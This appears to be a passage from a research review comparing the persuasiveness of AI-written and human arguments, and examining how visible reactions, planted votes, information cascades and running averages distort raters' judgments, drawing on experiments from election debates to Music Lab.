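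The review's 12 comparisons differed widely in their results. I², the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond sampling error, was 76 per cent, so the comparisons did not all measure the same underlying effect. An average near zero therefore does not mean that AI and people were equally persuasive in each comparison.

The review's search ended on 22 May 2025, and the models it covers are much older than most of those Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Five of the 12 estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven are based on a single written message instead of a conversation, so the AI couldn't answer objections or add information. The outcomes also varied, and two estimates, both for pro-vaccination messages, measured perceived persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues chose unusually skilled human competitors, which should have made AI's lead smaller, so the choice of competitors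 can't explain the gap.

It is harder to say which difference matters most. The review found no significant advantage for conversation over single messages when it examined that difference alone. An advantage appeared when it considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, but that analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results. It also implied that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which suggests it may have been fitting noise. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence because it directly varied the pace and length of replies. An AI limited to a short message may well do no better than a person, even if the same model does much better in a long conversation.

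### Objections to attitude measures

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who hears 14 minutes of arguments for a policy and then sees the same questions again has a fairly clear hint. The control group does not remove this problem, because its members heard no such arguments and so did not get that hint. Comparing AI with human persuaders helps more. Both groups get the same hint, so any pressure to comply should largely cancel out unless one kind of persuader makes its aim more obvious.

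Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the attitude questions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

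The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or a wish to please. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it hardly applies to the 11 points that disappeared. The follow-up doesn't show whether people changed their minds and then drifted back, or never changed them as much as they said.

Only about a seventh of AI's initial effect survived, and its lead over human persuaders shrank to 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment made a new choice about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

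Another objection is that participants are paid for their attention. Bloomberg Opinion's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) pointed out that researchers in an earlier study of AI conversations had to pay people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, and they accept that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

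An experiment that measures attitudes only among people who are paid to stay could find a much larger effect than a real campaign would have. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and one in a hundred agrees to a full conversation. If AI moves those people by 12.9 points and nobody else changes, the average change among everyone contacted is only 0.13 points. The experiment would measure a change of 12.9 points.

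Conversation can still persuade people outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes, and note that text conversations between volunteers and voters have measurably affected voting. For AI, the Zurich experiment on Reddit came closer to ordinary conditions, since nobody paid the forum's users to read the replies. But those users had asked others to challenge their views, which most voters have not done. To measure AI's effect in a real campaign, researchers would need to assign people at random before contacting them and count everyone they tried to reach, including those who never replied.

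## How far does seeing other people's reactions change a rater's verdict?

In the Reddit experiment, nobody could tell how far other users' reactions had affected a poster's decision to award a delta. To measure such an effect, researchers have to show people the same content, randomly assign them to see favourable or unfavourable reactions to it, and compare their verdicts. Most experiments of this kind use election debates, but two recent ones use a similar design to study AI persuasion.

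### An AI companion that agrees or holds out

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss their eating habits with an AI persuader that ran on GPT-4.1. In three of the four conditions a second AI, called Yuu, joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Each condition had 120 participants:

- With no companion, the participant talked with the persuader alone for five turns.
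- With an agreeing companion and a warm-up, Yuu first chatted with the participant about another habit, such as sleep or exercise. It then doubted the persuader for two turns and came round in the third.
- With an agreeing companion and no warm-up, Yuu came round at the same point but had not chatted with the participant beforehand.
- With a resistant companion and a warm-up, Yuu chatted first and never agreed.

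After the conversation, participants rated how persuasive the persuader was, from 1 to 5. To measure attitude change, Sasaki and Inaba asked people before the conversation how often they ate three meals a day, or whether they considered nutritional balance, and afterwards what they would like to do in future, also on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the differences between conditions. The non-significant figures for attitude change are calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

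| Comparison | Perceived persuasiveness | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with warm-up, against resistant | +0.37 | +0.63 |
| Agreeing without warm-up, against resistant | +0.40 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Agreeing with warm-up, against agreeing without | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.43 |
| Agreeing with warm-up, against no companion | Not significant | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Agreeing without warm-up, against no companion | Not significant | −0.16 (not significant) |
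| Resistant, against no companion | Not significant | −0.36 |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that a companion who gives way makes persuasion more effective. That is true compared with a companion who resists, but neither version in which the companion, Yuu, agreed did significantly better than having no companion. The only clear difference from the control condition was that persuasion was less effective when Yuu resisted. Agreement could still have a real benefit, because if individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, an experiment of this size would miss a true gain of 0.27 points more than half the time.

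The differences in perceived persuasiveness are still large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one argument should average 3.4 and another 3.2. If raters read the better argument beside a resistant companion and the weaker one beside an agreeing companion, a 0.4-point gap between the two conditions would put the weaker argument ahead by 0.2.

The resistant version of Yuu also kept raising doubts and objections through all five turns, and the persuader had instructions to answer them. Participants in that condition therefore read a different conversation, with more arguments against changing their diet. A rater who sees only a low average score gets no such arguments, so the score might have a weaker effect.

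Participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. In the two agreeing conditions, acceptance jumped in the third turn, when Yuu began to agree, while in the control condition it rose more gradually. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was still sceptical, people in the agreeing conditions accepted less than people who had no companion. Part of the jump may therefore be a recovery from the effect of Yuu's earlier doubts.

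The procedure may also have made the jump look sharper. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether Yuu had accepted a persuasive message, and they had to get at least seven of ten examples right. They gave their turn-by-turn ratings only after the whole conversation, with every utterance in front of them. By then the purpose of the study was fairly easy to guess, and some people may have marked their own acceptance as rising where they saw Yuu's rise.

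Among people with an agreeing companion, the warm-up raised attitude change by 0.43 points but left perceived persuasiveness almost unchanged. A researcher who had collected only persuasiveness ratings would have concluded that the warm-up made no difference.

It is unclear how far these figures carry over to human companions. Yuu had a robot icon, and participants knew it was a dialogue agent. Sasaki and Inaba cite one experiment that repeated Asch's line task with robots and found no significant conformity, and another that did find it. All the conversations were about healthy eating, which few people oppose in principle, and all the participants came from one Japanese crowdsourcing site. People might resist a political argument more firmly, or rely more on what others think of it.

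### Several AIs with one opinion

A person may also meet several AIs that all take the same side, for example in the replies to a social media post. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of AIs matters. They randomly assigned 93 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

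The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same set in every condition. A single agent made all the arguments, while groups of three or five agents took turns. A language model added only short replies to what the participant said. Participants therefore got much the same arguments for each position, and the main difference was how many agents presented them.

When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a 6-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one, even though people who faced five felt more pressure. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. On a 7-point scale of normative influence, people who faced five agents averaged 3.83 and 3.72 on the two topics, compared with 3.13 and 2.92 for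 people who faced one.

Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed so hard that some people resisted to protect their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each condition, chance could also explain why three agents had a significant effect and five did not. The five-agent group was also almost seven years younger on average than the one-agent group, and in the five-agent condition younger people reported more pressure on one of the topics. If that relationship held across conditions, age would account for about a third of the difference in pressure on that topic.

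The agents did not significantly increase informational influence, the sense that others' opinions are evidence. People may have assumed that the agents all ran on the same system, in which case five copies of one model would provide no more evidence than one. The result may not hold for human raters, who could have noticed different things.

Song and colleagues also asked people whether the agents' arguments were accurate and convincing, which is close to measuring perceived persuasiveness. When the agents disagreed with them, 32 per cent said yes with one agent, 27 per cent with three and 36 per cent with five. Three agents moved opinions more than one did, but people did not find their arguments more convincing. Yuu's warm-up likewise changed what people thought about the topic without changing how they judged the persuasion.

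### A faked approval line in an election debate

Neither experiment showed people the reactions of other human raters. Some broadcasters show viewers such reactions during election debates, using a moving line on the screen nicknamed "the worm". It plots the average approval of a small group of undecided voters who turn a dial as they watch. ITV's line for the 2010 British debates came from only 20 people.

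In *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) replaced the line with one of their own. On 29 April 2010 they invited 150 students to watch that year's last debate live, and randomly assigned 75 to each of two lecture theatres. The candidates were Gordon Brown, the Labour prime minister; David Cameron, the Conservative leader; and Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader. The researchers told the students that the study was about memory.

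From his office, Davis moved an invented line up and down in response to the debate, and a computer program made two versions of it, one for each theatre. In the first theatre, the line rose 25 per cent more steeply and fell 25 per cent less steeply when Brown spoke, and did the opposite when Clegg or Cameron spoke. In the second theatre, Clegg had the advantage instead, so Cameron was at a disadvantage in both.

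After the debate, the researchers asked viewers who had won, regardless of which party they preferred. Among viewers who saw the line that favoured Brown, 47 per cent named Brown and 35 per cent Clegg. Among those who saw the line that favoured Clegg, 9 per cent named Brown and 79 per cent Clegg. Cameron, widely judged the winner in larger national polls, got 13 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second.

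The line also affected whom people wanted as prime minister, even after Davis and colleagues accounted for each person's preference before the debate. This effect is closer to attitude change than to a verdict on the performance. The researchers told everyone about the deception that evening, so they could not test whether the effect would have lasted until election day.

#### Two rooms, two lines

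The design makes it hard to say how much of the 38-percentage-point gap in Brown's support came from the line. All the people who saw one version sat in the same room. If a few of them laughed at Brown's answers, the people around them could hear it and might change their verdicts, with or without the line.

People watching debates react aloud. In *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues (2018) observed 362 students in seven rooms during the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Laughter was the most common response. Rooms tended to react more strongly when the studio audience reacted at the same moment than when they reacted alone. Davis and colleagues do not report how much the students in their two theatres laughed or commented.

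If the 150 verdicts were independent, the 38-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If the verdicts of any two people in the same room had a correlation of 0.05, the margin would grow to 28 points, because each room of 75 would be equivalent to only about 16 independent raters by the formula for the effective number of raters, 75 / (1 + 74 × 0.05). With a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 38 points, as large as the gap. The experiment can't show which figure is right, because it had only one room for each line.

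The line may also have caused some of the reactions in the room. If it dipped during an answer and people then groaned, the groans would have added to its effect. A broadcaster who wants to know how the line affects friends watching together would count the groans as part of that effect. A displayed average could have a smaller effect on someone rating alone at a computer, who would not hear them.

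Davis and colleagues also had no randomly assigned group that watched without a line. For comparison, they asked 61 other students from the campus who had seen the debate to name the winner. These students divided much more evenly between the candidates, which suggests that the two lines had moved verdicts in opposite directions. But they answered a day later, when they could have read news coverage and polls, and some may have watched a broadcast with a real line. The experiment gives good evidence that verdicts differed between the two theatres, but weaker evidence of how the verdicts in either theatre differed from those of viewers who saw no reactions.

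### Other debates and a talent show

Other experiments make it less likely that the result was a fluke in one lecture theatre. *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments on American presidential debates. In one, groups of 15 to 20 people watched parts of the 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale and turned dials to record their opinions. The researchers told them that a line on the screen showed the group's average, but had programmed the line in advance to favour one candidate.

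On average, people gave the higher rating to whichever candidate the line favoured. According to Mitchell (2015) in the *International Journal of Communication*, those who saw the line favour Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those who saw it favour Mondale rated Reagan more than 20 points below him, a total swing of about 36 points. Davis and colleagues point out that the dials may have exaggerated the effect, because they encouraged people to compare their own movements with the line's. The students also had no vote to cast, because the election was long over.

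Fein and colleagues addressed the second problem in another experiment, in which people watched the last debate of a campaign that was still under way. Some of the viewers were actors working for the researchers, and their reactions again greatly shifted how others judged the candidates. In two further experiments, the researchers edited a recording so that some viewers saw it without certain one-liners or without the studio audience's reaction to them. The audience's reactions also influenced viewers' judgements.

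Smaller edits do not always change ratings. In *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, Stewart, Dye and Senior removed the audience's laughter from a five-minute news report about Reagan. Viewers then rated him as less warm, but no less competent. In a second, preregistered experiment, removing the laughter did not change ratings of his charisma. Audience reactions can therefore change one rating of a speaker without changing another, so a finding about warmth does not establish that ratings of persuasiveness would also change.

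In a study summarised by Davis and colleagues, Weaver, Huck and Brosius (2009) showed people clips from the German version of the television talent show *Pop Idol*, with a line that supposedly gave an earlier audience's opinions. Each person saw a negative, neutral or positive line. The negative line lowered people's ratings of the performance and their enjoyment of it. The positive line produced about the same ratings as the neutral one.

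This resembles the result with Yuu, whose resistance did more harm than their agreement did good. One possible reason is that viewers expect a polite audience to approve, so they learn more from disapproval. But the debate experiments compared lines that favoured opposing candidates, so they can't separate help for one side from harm to the other. Two experiments, one on singing and one on diet, are too few to show that favourable reactions to AI-written arguments are harmless.

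The effect probably also depends on the question raters have to answer. Mitchell describes a doctoral study by Barbara Wolf (2010), who showed 100 Germans a recorded Austrian debate with invented approval lines. The lines influenced what viewers thought other people believed more than they influenced the viewers' own verdicts. Winning a debate depends partly on how an audience responds, so raters can reasonably use the audience's approval as evidence of who won, but not of how convincing they themselves find an argument. The debate results may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary ratings of perceived persuasiveness, and be a better guide when raters have to say how persuasive most people would find a message.

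### What weakens the influence

Firm prior views partly protect raters from the influence of other people's reactions. In the British experiment, people's preferred prime minister before the debate predicted their choice of winner better than the line did. Of the 48 people who had preferred Clegg, 75 per cent thought he won, and of the 25 who had preferred Brown, 60 per cent thought Brown won. But even when Davis and colleagues left out everyone who had been undecided, the line affected which prime minister people wanted afterwards.

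Results are less consistent on whether party loyalty changes the effect of other people's reactions. In a small part of their 2016 study, Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues had 34 people in West Texas turn dials to show how much they liked the candidate who was speaking. The effect of studio applause on their ratings depended on their party identity, while laughter had no significant effect. In Saks's experiment with college students, however, on-screen approval lines influenced judgments of candidates regardless of the students' stated affiliation. The two studies tested different signals, and people may find it easier to dismiss applause as coming from the other party's supporters than to dismiss a line presented as the views of undecided voters.

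Davis and colleagues also cite earlier research that found weaker social influence when more depended on the judgement. Their own participants could vote in the coming election, but the line still influenced them. High stakes may reduce the effect without removing it, and no experiment here varied the stakes while holding everything else constant. The kind of stake also matters, since Deutsch and Gerard increased conformity by offering theatre tickets as a reward to whole groups.

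Careful thought may change which social signals people respond to without making them rely less on what others think. Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, describe studies in which people read news accounts before a debate. Readers high in "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thought, were not impressed by a bare prediction that a candidate would do well, but they responded to a more complicated account of why an apparent weakness might help the candidate. Readers low in need for cognition showed the opposite pattern. By analogy, a careful rater might disregard an average rating of 4.1 on the screen and still follow a comment that explains why the argument works.

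Paid raters of AI-written text often lack these protections. Someone who scores thirty arguments in an afternoon may have no firm view on most of the topics, nothing to lose from a poor judgement and little time to reread. But raters usually see much less of other people's reactions than the debate viewers did, and a small number beside a text is easier to ignore than a line that crosses the speakers' heads for 90 minutes.

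### Whether raters notice

Most of the debate viewers did not realise that the researchers had tampered with the line. Only 13 per cent said they were sure of it, and that figure may be too high because the question raised the possibility. The results followed the same pattern when Davis and colleagues looked only at people who had suspected nothing.

The line still had a significant effect on the choice of winner among the 65 viewers who said they mostly disagreed with the supposed undecided voters. Keeping only raters who say they do not accept the displayed score would therefore fail to recover the ratings they would have given without seeing it.

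Davis and colleagues go further and argue that the line influenced viewers beyond what they remembered of it. They asked viewers which candidate the line had favoured, but the answers did not help predict whom viewers named as the winner once they accounted for which line each viewer had seen. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a single question after a long debate measures people's impressions only roughly, and a rough measure would add little to the prediction even if viewers had followed the line deliberately.

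In the experiment with several AI agents, people's own reports were also an uncertain guide to whether their opinions had changed. The share who described some change of opinion after facing disagreement rose from 18 per cent with one agent to 29 per cent with three and 37 per cent with five, but their answers on the opinion scale did not show the same steady rise. Most people denied feeling any pressure to agree, including 80 per cent of those who faced five agents.

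Checking whether scores lie closer together when raters can see one another's opinions can miss the influence, as Urano and Thompson show in *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*. They asked people to write a verdict on each photograph and then score it from 1 to 5 for beauty, interest and artistry. For half of the photographs, each person read what one earlier participant had written before writing their own verdict.

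Verdicts from people who had read an earlier evaluation of a photograph resembled it more closely, in both tone and the details mentioned, than verdicts from people who had not. People who had read the same evaluation also tended to pick out the same details. Yet their scores varied about as much as those of people who worked alone, although the average could still have changed. Judgments of photographs may also depend more on taste than judgments of arguments do. But a rater who reads a colleague's note about a weak statistic in an AI-written argument could easily look for the same flaw, and if later raters see that rater's verdict too, one early remark can affect many later ones.

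## When do the first few reactions decide the final score?

When raters can see earlier ratings, a few high ratings given early by chance might lead to a high final score for an argument, or their effect might fade as more people rate it. A score is path-dependent if it depends on the order of the first ratings or on chance differences in them, and not only on the content. Researchers test for this by planting the first ratings themselves, or by having several separate groups rate the same items and comparing the results.

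### Planted votes on a news site

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a website where users share news and vote one another's comments up or down. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a planted upvote, a planted downvote or neither.

The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 per cent more likely than usual to upvote it. For example, if 50 in every 1,000 viewers would normally upvote a comment, 66 would do so after a planted upvote. These comments ended up with ratings from other users that were 25 per cent higher on average, according to MIT News. Viewers did not downvote them more than usual, so downvotes did not offset the early lead.

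Planted downvotes brought more downvotes but also more upvotes, and on average the comments recovered. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. Individual comments could still have finished with the wrong score, because the average would not change if half of them lost two points and half gained two.

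Part of the asymmetry comes from turnout. Voting was optional, and both kinds of planted vote led more people to vote on a comment. People on this site tended to vote up, so extra voters raised scores even if nobody's opinion changed. For example, if 80 per cent of votes are upvotes, ten extra voters add eight points and subtract two, for a net gain of six. Turnout and herding both raise the score after a planted upvote, but after a planted downvote, turnout raises it while herding lowers it.

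Planted votes affected turnout, but they also changed how some people judged the comments. Taylor and his colleagues found little evidence that the votes attracted a different type of voter, yet the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence. Duncan Watts, then a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site.

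Hired raters have to score every argument, so turnout can't change the result. The 25 per cent figure may be too high for a paid panel, but a panel would also lack the extra voters who helped unfairly downvoted comments recover. The absence of these voters may be one reason why negative reactions had a larger effect than positive ones in the experiments with the AI companion Yuu and the talent show, where everyone had to give a verdict.

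The effect also varied by topic. Muchnik and colleagues found herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The politics result is relevant because persuasive AI output is often about politics, but an upvote may express agreement or amusement as easily as a judgement that the comment is persuasive. *Meta*, a forum post about the experiment, points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity. On a site that does, an early upvote would also bring a comment more readers.

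### Eight versions of the same music chart

Experiments with planted votes show that a head start can last, but not how much results would vary if nobody interfered. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them.

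Participants in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every world started with zero downloads, the same songs and similar people, so any differences between them beyond sampling error had to come from social influence.

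The independent condition also provided a measure of quality, which was a song's popularity when nobody could see what others had chosen. This is close to using the average latent rating as the target, although it was based on downloads instead of stars.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent condition. The hits also differed from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs moved most in the rankings, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads.

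Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the website listed them by popularity for people who could see the counts, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

Anyone who saw only one world would have found clear favourites and might have thought they reflected a shared taste. A single crowd's ratings of AI-written arguments can mislead in the same way if raters see the scores so far, because strong agreement within one crowd does not show that another crowd would rate the arguments similarly.

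But early reactions probably affect final scores less when raters have to judge particular items than they did in Music Lab. With 48 songs to choose from, most people tried only a few, and the download counts helped them decide which. A good song could fail because hardly anyone listened to it. If a researcher gives every rater the same arguments, early scores can still change their opinions, but they will read the unpopular arguments too.

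### How an information cascade starts

Following the crowd can be sensible for each person and still produce a bad collective verdict. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people do best to copy those before them regardless of their own information.

In a hypothetical example, raters take turns choosing the more persuasive of two arguments, and argument A is the right answer. Each rater's private impression is right 70 per cent of the time, and each rater sees what earlier raters chose but not why.

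1. The first rater has nothing else to go on, so they follow their own impression and are right 70 per cent of the time.
2. The second rater makes the same choice if their impression agrees with it. If it does not, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two choices match, the third rater should copy them even if their own impression disagrees. Their impression cancels out the first rater's, and the second rater's choice tips the balance.
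4. The fourth rater learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice anyway. They are therefore in the same position and should also copy, as should everyone after them.

The chance that the first two raters both choose correctly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and the chance that they both choose wrongly is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. The remaining 0.21 is the chance that their choices differ. In that case the choices cancel out, and the third rater is in the same position as the first. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 per cent.

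By the sixth rater, 99 per cent of sequences have entered a cascade. A crowd of a thousand would be right about 75 per cent of the time, less often than the majority of three people who each decided alone (78 per cent). The majority of 101 people who each decided alone would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), by three of the same economists and Omer Tamuz, describes such mass behaviour as fragile. A cascade of a thousand people may depend on the impressions of only two, so a little new public evidence can reverse it.

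Real people do not copy as readily as the model assumes. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed an experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which people guessed which of two urns a ball had come from. Each person saw one ball in private and all the earlier guesses. When about 90 per cent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of people guessed wrong, compared with 57 per cent when about 64 per cent of the earlier guesses were wrong.

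Participants earned money for correct guesses and would have earned more by copying others more often. But each person who trusted their own ball gave later participants new information, which helped the group recover.

### When raters see a running average

A cascade needs people to choose between a few options. On a finer scale, raters can move part of the way towards the crowd, so their scores still reveal something about their own opinion. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model this case. Their work is mathematical and does not include an experiment. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each rater sees the average of all earlier scores:

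expressed rating = w × (average seen) + (1 − w) × (latent rating)

The weight w measures how strongly the average influences a rater. A rater with w = 0 ignores the average, and one with w = 1 copies it. In the earlier sugar-tax example, w was 0.5 because raters entered the midpoint between their own opinion and the average.

Let x be the average on the screen. If w does not depend on x, the next score will on average be

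(mean of w) × x + mean of [(1 − w) × latent rating]

If this is higher than x, the average tends to rise, and if it is lower, the average tends to fall. The average can settle only where the two are equal. Solving for x gives

long-run average = mean of [(1 − w) × latent rating] / (1 − mean of w)

This is a weighted average of the latent ratings, in which people who are harder to influence count for more. If susceptibility is unrelated to opinion, the score settles at the true mean, the average of all the latent ratings. If they are related, it settles away from the true mean, however many people take part.

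Suppose half the raters have a latent rating of 0.9 and w = 0.2, while the other half have a latent rating of 0.5 and w = 0.6. The true mean is 0.70. The mean of (1 − w) × latent rating is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.46, and the mean of w is 0.4, so the score settles at 0.46 / 0.6, or about 0.77. At that point the first group gives about 0.87 on average, close to its latent rating, and the second gives about 0.66, which is 0.16 above its own.

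This error can reverse a ranking. If everyone had a latent rating of 0.75 for a competing argument, its score would settle at 0.75 and it would rank second, despite having the higher true mean. This could easily happen with AI-written arguments if, for example, people who already support a tax are surer of their ratings than people who have never thought about it.

#### How quickly early errors fade

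In this version of the model, the starting point does not affect the long-run average, but its influence can take a long time to disappear. The table shows the expected averages if someone planted ten scores of 1.0 before the raters in the example arrived. These averages include the planted scores.

| Total scores | Raters see the average | Raters work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
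| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

With 100 scores, the average is 0.13 too high when raters can see it, compared with 0.03 when they can't. About half of the 0.13 error comes from the planted scores and would fade with more raters. The rest comes from the link between opinion and susceptibility and would remain.

When all raters are equally influenced by earlier scores, an early error still fades from the average, but more slowly than if they had worked alone. In the sugar-tax example, the first person's error had a weight of about 11 per cent in the average of 100 scores. That weight would fall to about 3.6 per cent with 1,000 scores and 1.1 per cent with 10,000. If the raters had worked alone, it would have been 1 per cent with 100 scores.

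#### When there are two possible end points

The result can change if w depends on how far a rater's opinion is from the average. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that the score has only one end point if people pay less attention to the average the further it is from their own opinion. Early raters then can't change the long-run score, although it may still differ from the true mean. Two end points are possible if people pay more attention to the average when it is further from their opinion, perhaps because they conclude that their own experience was unusual.

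In a simplified case, half the raters (the critics) have a latent rating of 0.1 and half (the enthusiasts) have 0.9, so the true mean is 0.50. Raters within 0.4 of the average keep their own rating, while those further away give the average a weight of 0.9. If the average is above 0.5, the enthusiasts keep their rating and the critics move most of the way towards the average, so the score settles at about 0.83. If it is below 0.5, the reverse happens and the score settles at about 0.17. The first rater sees no average, so their own rating practically decides which of the two scores results.

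Such large errors also require a divided population. In one set of calculations by Kontalexi and colleagues, with a true mean of 0.7, the final score could settle at two different values only when latent ratings clustered strongly near the ends of the scale. With milder disagreement, it settled at a single value that still differed from the true mean.

Political arguments often divide people in this way, but people with firm views may well dismiss an average that contradicts them. In the British debate experiment, prior preferences predicted verdicts better than the approval line did. The final score seems more likely to have two possible end points when raters disagree sharply but are unsure of their own judgement, for example about whether a technical argument is sound.

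The model also treats good and bad starts alike, so it can't reproduce the asymmetry that Muchnik and colleagues found. It doesn't account for people who exaggerate their rating to pull the average towards their own view, though Kontalexi and colleagues mention evidence of this on some websites.

### Do crowds correct themselves?

Van de Rijt argues that the first few reactions usually don't decide the final score, because a worse option's early lead tends to shrink. If 95 per cent of people so far have chosen the worse option, the next people might choose it 55 per cent of the time. That is far more often than if they decided alone, but it still lowers the option's overall share, so later people see a smaller lead and follow it less. A worse option can keep its lead only if people go on choosing it at least as often as earlier people did.

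He applied this test to Music Lab by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the ranking in the independent condition. The later half matched that ranking more closely than the earlier half in 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the correlation for a sample of similar size from people who saw no counts.

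| Order of songs | Earlier half | Later half | No counts shown, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| By popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When the songs were in random order, later choices matched quality almost as well as independent choices did. When the website sorted them by popularity, later choices still matched quality clearly less well than independent choices at the end. Van de Rijt regards the correction as nearly complete in both experiments, which is generous for the one sorted by popularity.

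Van de Rijt also ran his own experiment on Mechanical Turk, with longer sequences of choices than in the earlier studies. Its 5,068 participants faced seven choices between two options, such as pictures, pieces of music and environmental proposals. When people saw no vote counts, 31 to 41 per cent chose the less popular option. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave that option about 93 per cent of the planted votes, with 100 to 138 against 7 to 9. The first 100 people chose it about half the time on average, and later people chose it less often. The more popular option eventually took the lead in all seven cases.

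People appear less likely to follow misleading ratings when the options differ in quality. In a wine-tasting experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, people saw four invented sets of grades before giving their own. Two of the wines were identical, and 66 per cent of people preferred the one with better grades, counting ties as half. But when the grades favoured a wine that contained vinegar, only 17 per cent ranked it above an untainted one.

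Planted ratings also had little effect on written product reviews, which are closer to persuasive text than wine or music are. In an earlier experiment by van de Rijt and colleagues, good reviews that began with four positive ratings later received only 1.19 times as many positive ratings as reviews that began with none.

#### Evidence of lock-in

Other experiments have ended in lock-in, a lasting majority for the option that fewer people would choose on their own. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why this happens in some experiments but not others. They argue that people respond strongly to which option is ahead, even by a little, and much less to the size of its lead.

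Suppose 45 per cent of people choose argument A and 55 per cent choose argument B when the two are level, a difference in appeal of 10 points. If A's share of new votes jumps by 20 points, from 35 to 55 per cent, when it moves from just behind to just ahead, A can stay ahead indefinitely. If the jump is only 6 points, from 42 to 48 per cent, A's lead disappears. An early lead for the less appealing argument can therefore lock in whenever the jump exceeds the difference in appeal.

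Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this rule against 57 items from three experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one group for 27 of the 28 items where the jump was larger, and for 5 of the 29 where it was not.

In the first of these experiments, by van de Rijt, no item locked in. The second, by Macy and colleagues, asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. Participants saw which party had supported each statement more so far, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to agree ended up supporting the statement more in at least one group. In the third, Frey and van de Rijt asked 30 quiz questions and displayed vote counts, and some of the questions locked in.

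Counting an item as locked in when even one group chose the weaker option makes lock-in look more common than it is. If 48 per cent of people preferred the weaker option and everyone decided alone, that option would still win in about 31 per cent of groups of 100, and almost certainly in at least one of ten such groups. Chance may therefore explain the results for some of the close quiz questions. It is a less likely explanation for the political statements, where social influence was strong.

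#### What divides the two sides

The two sides largely agree that other people's choices affect individuals. Their results differ mainly because of what participants saw and how close the options were in appeal. When participants see only which option is ahead, a narrow lead influences them as much as a huge one, so an early lead is more likely to last. When they see exact counts, a false lead can usually shrink, unless the two options are nearly equal in appeal.

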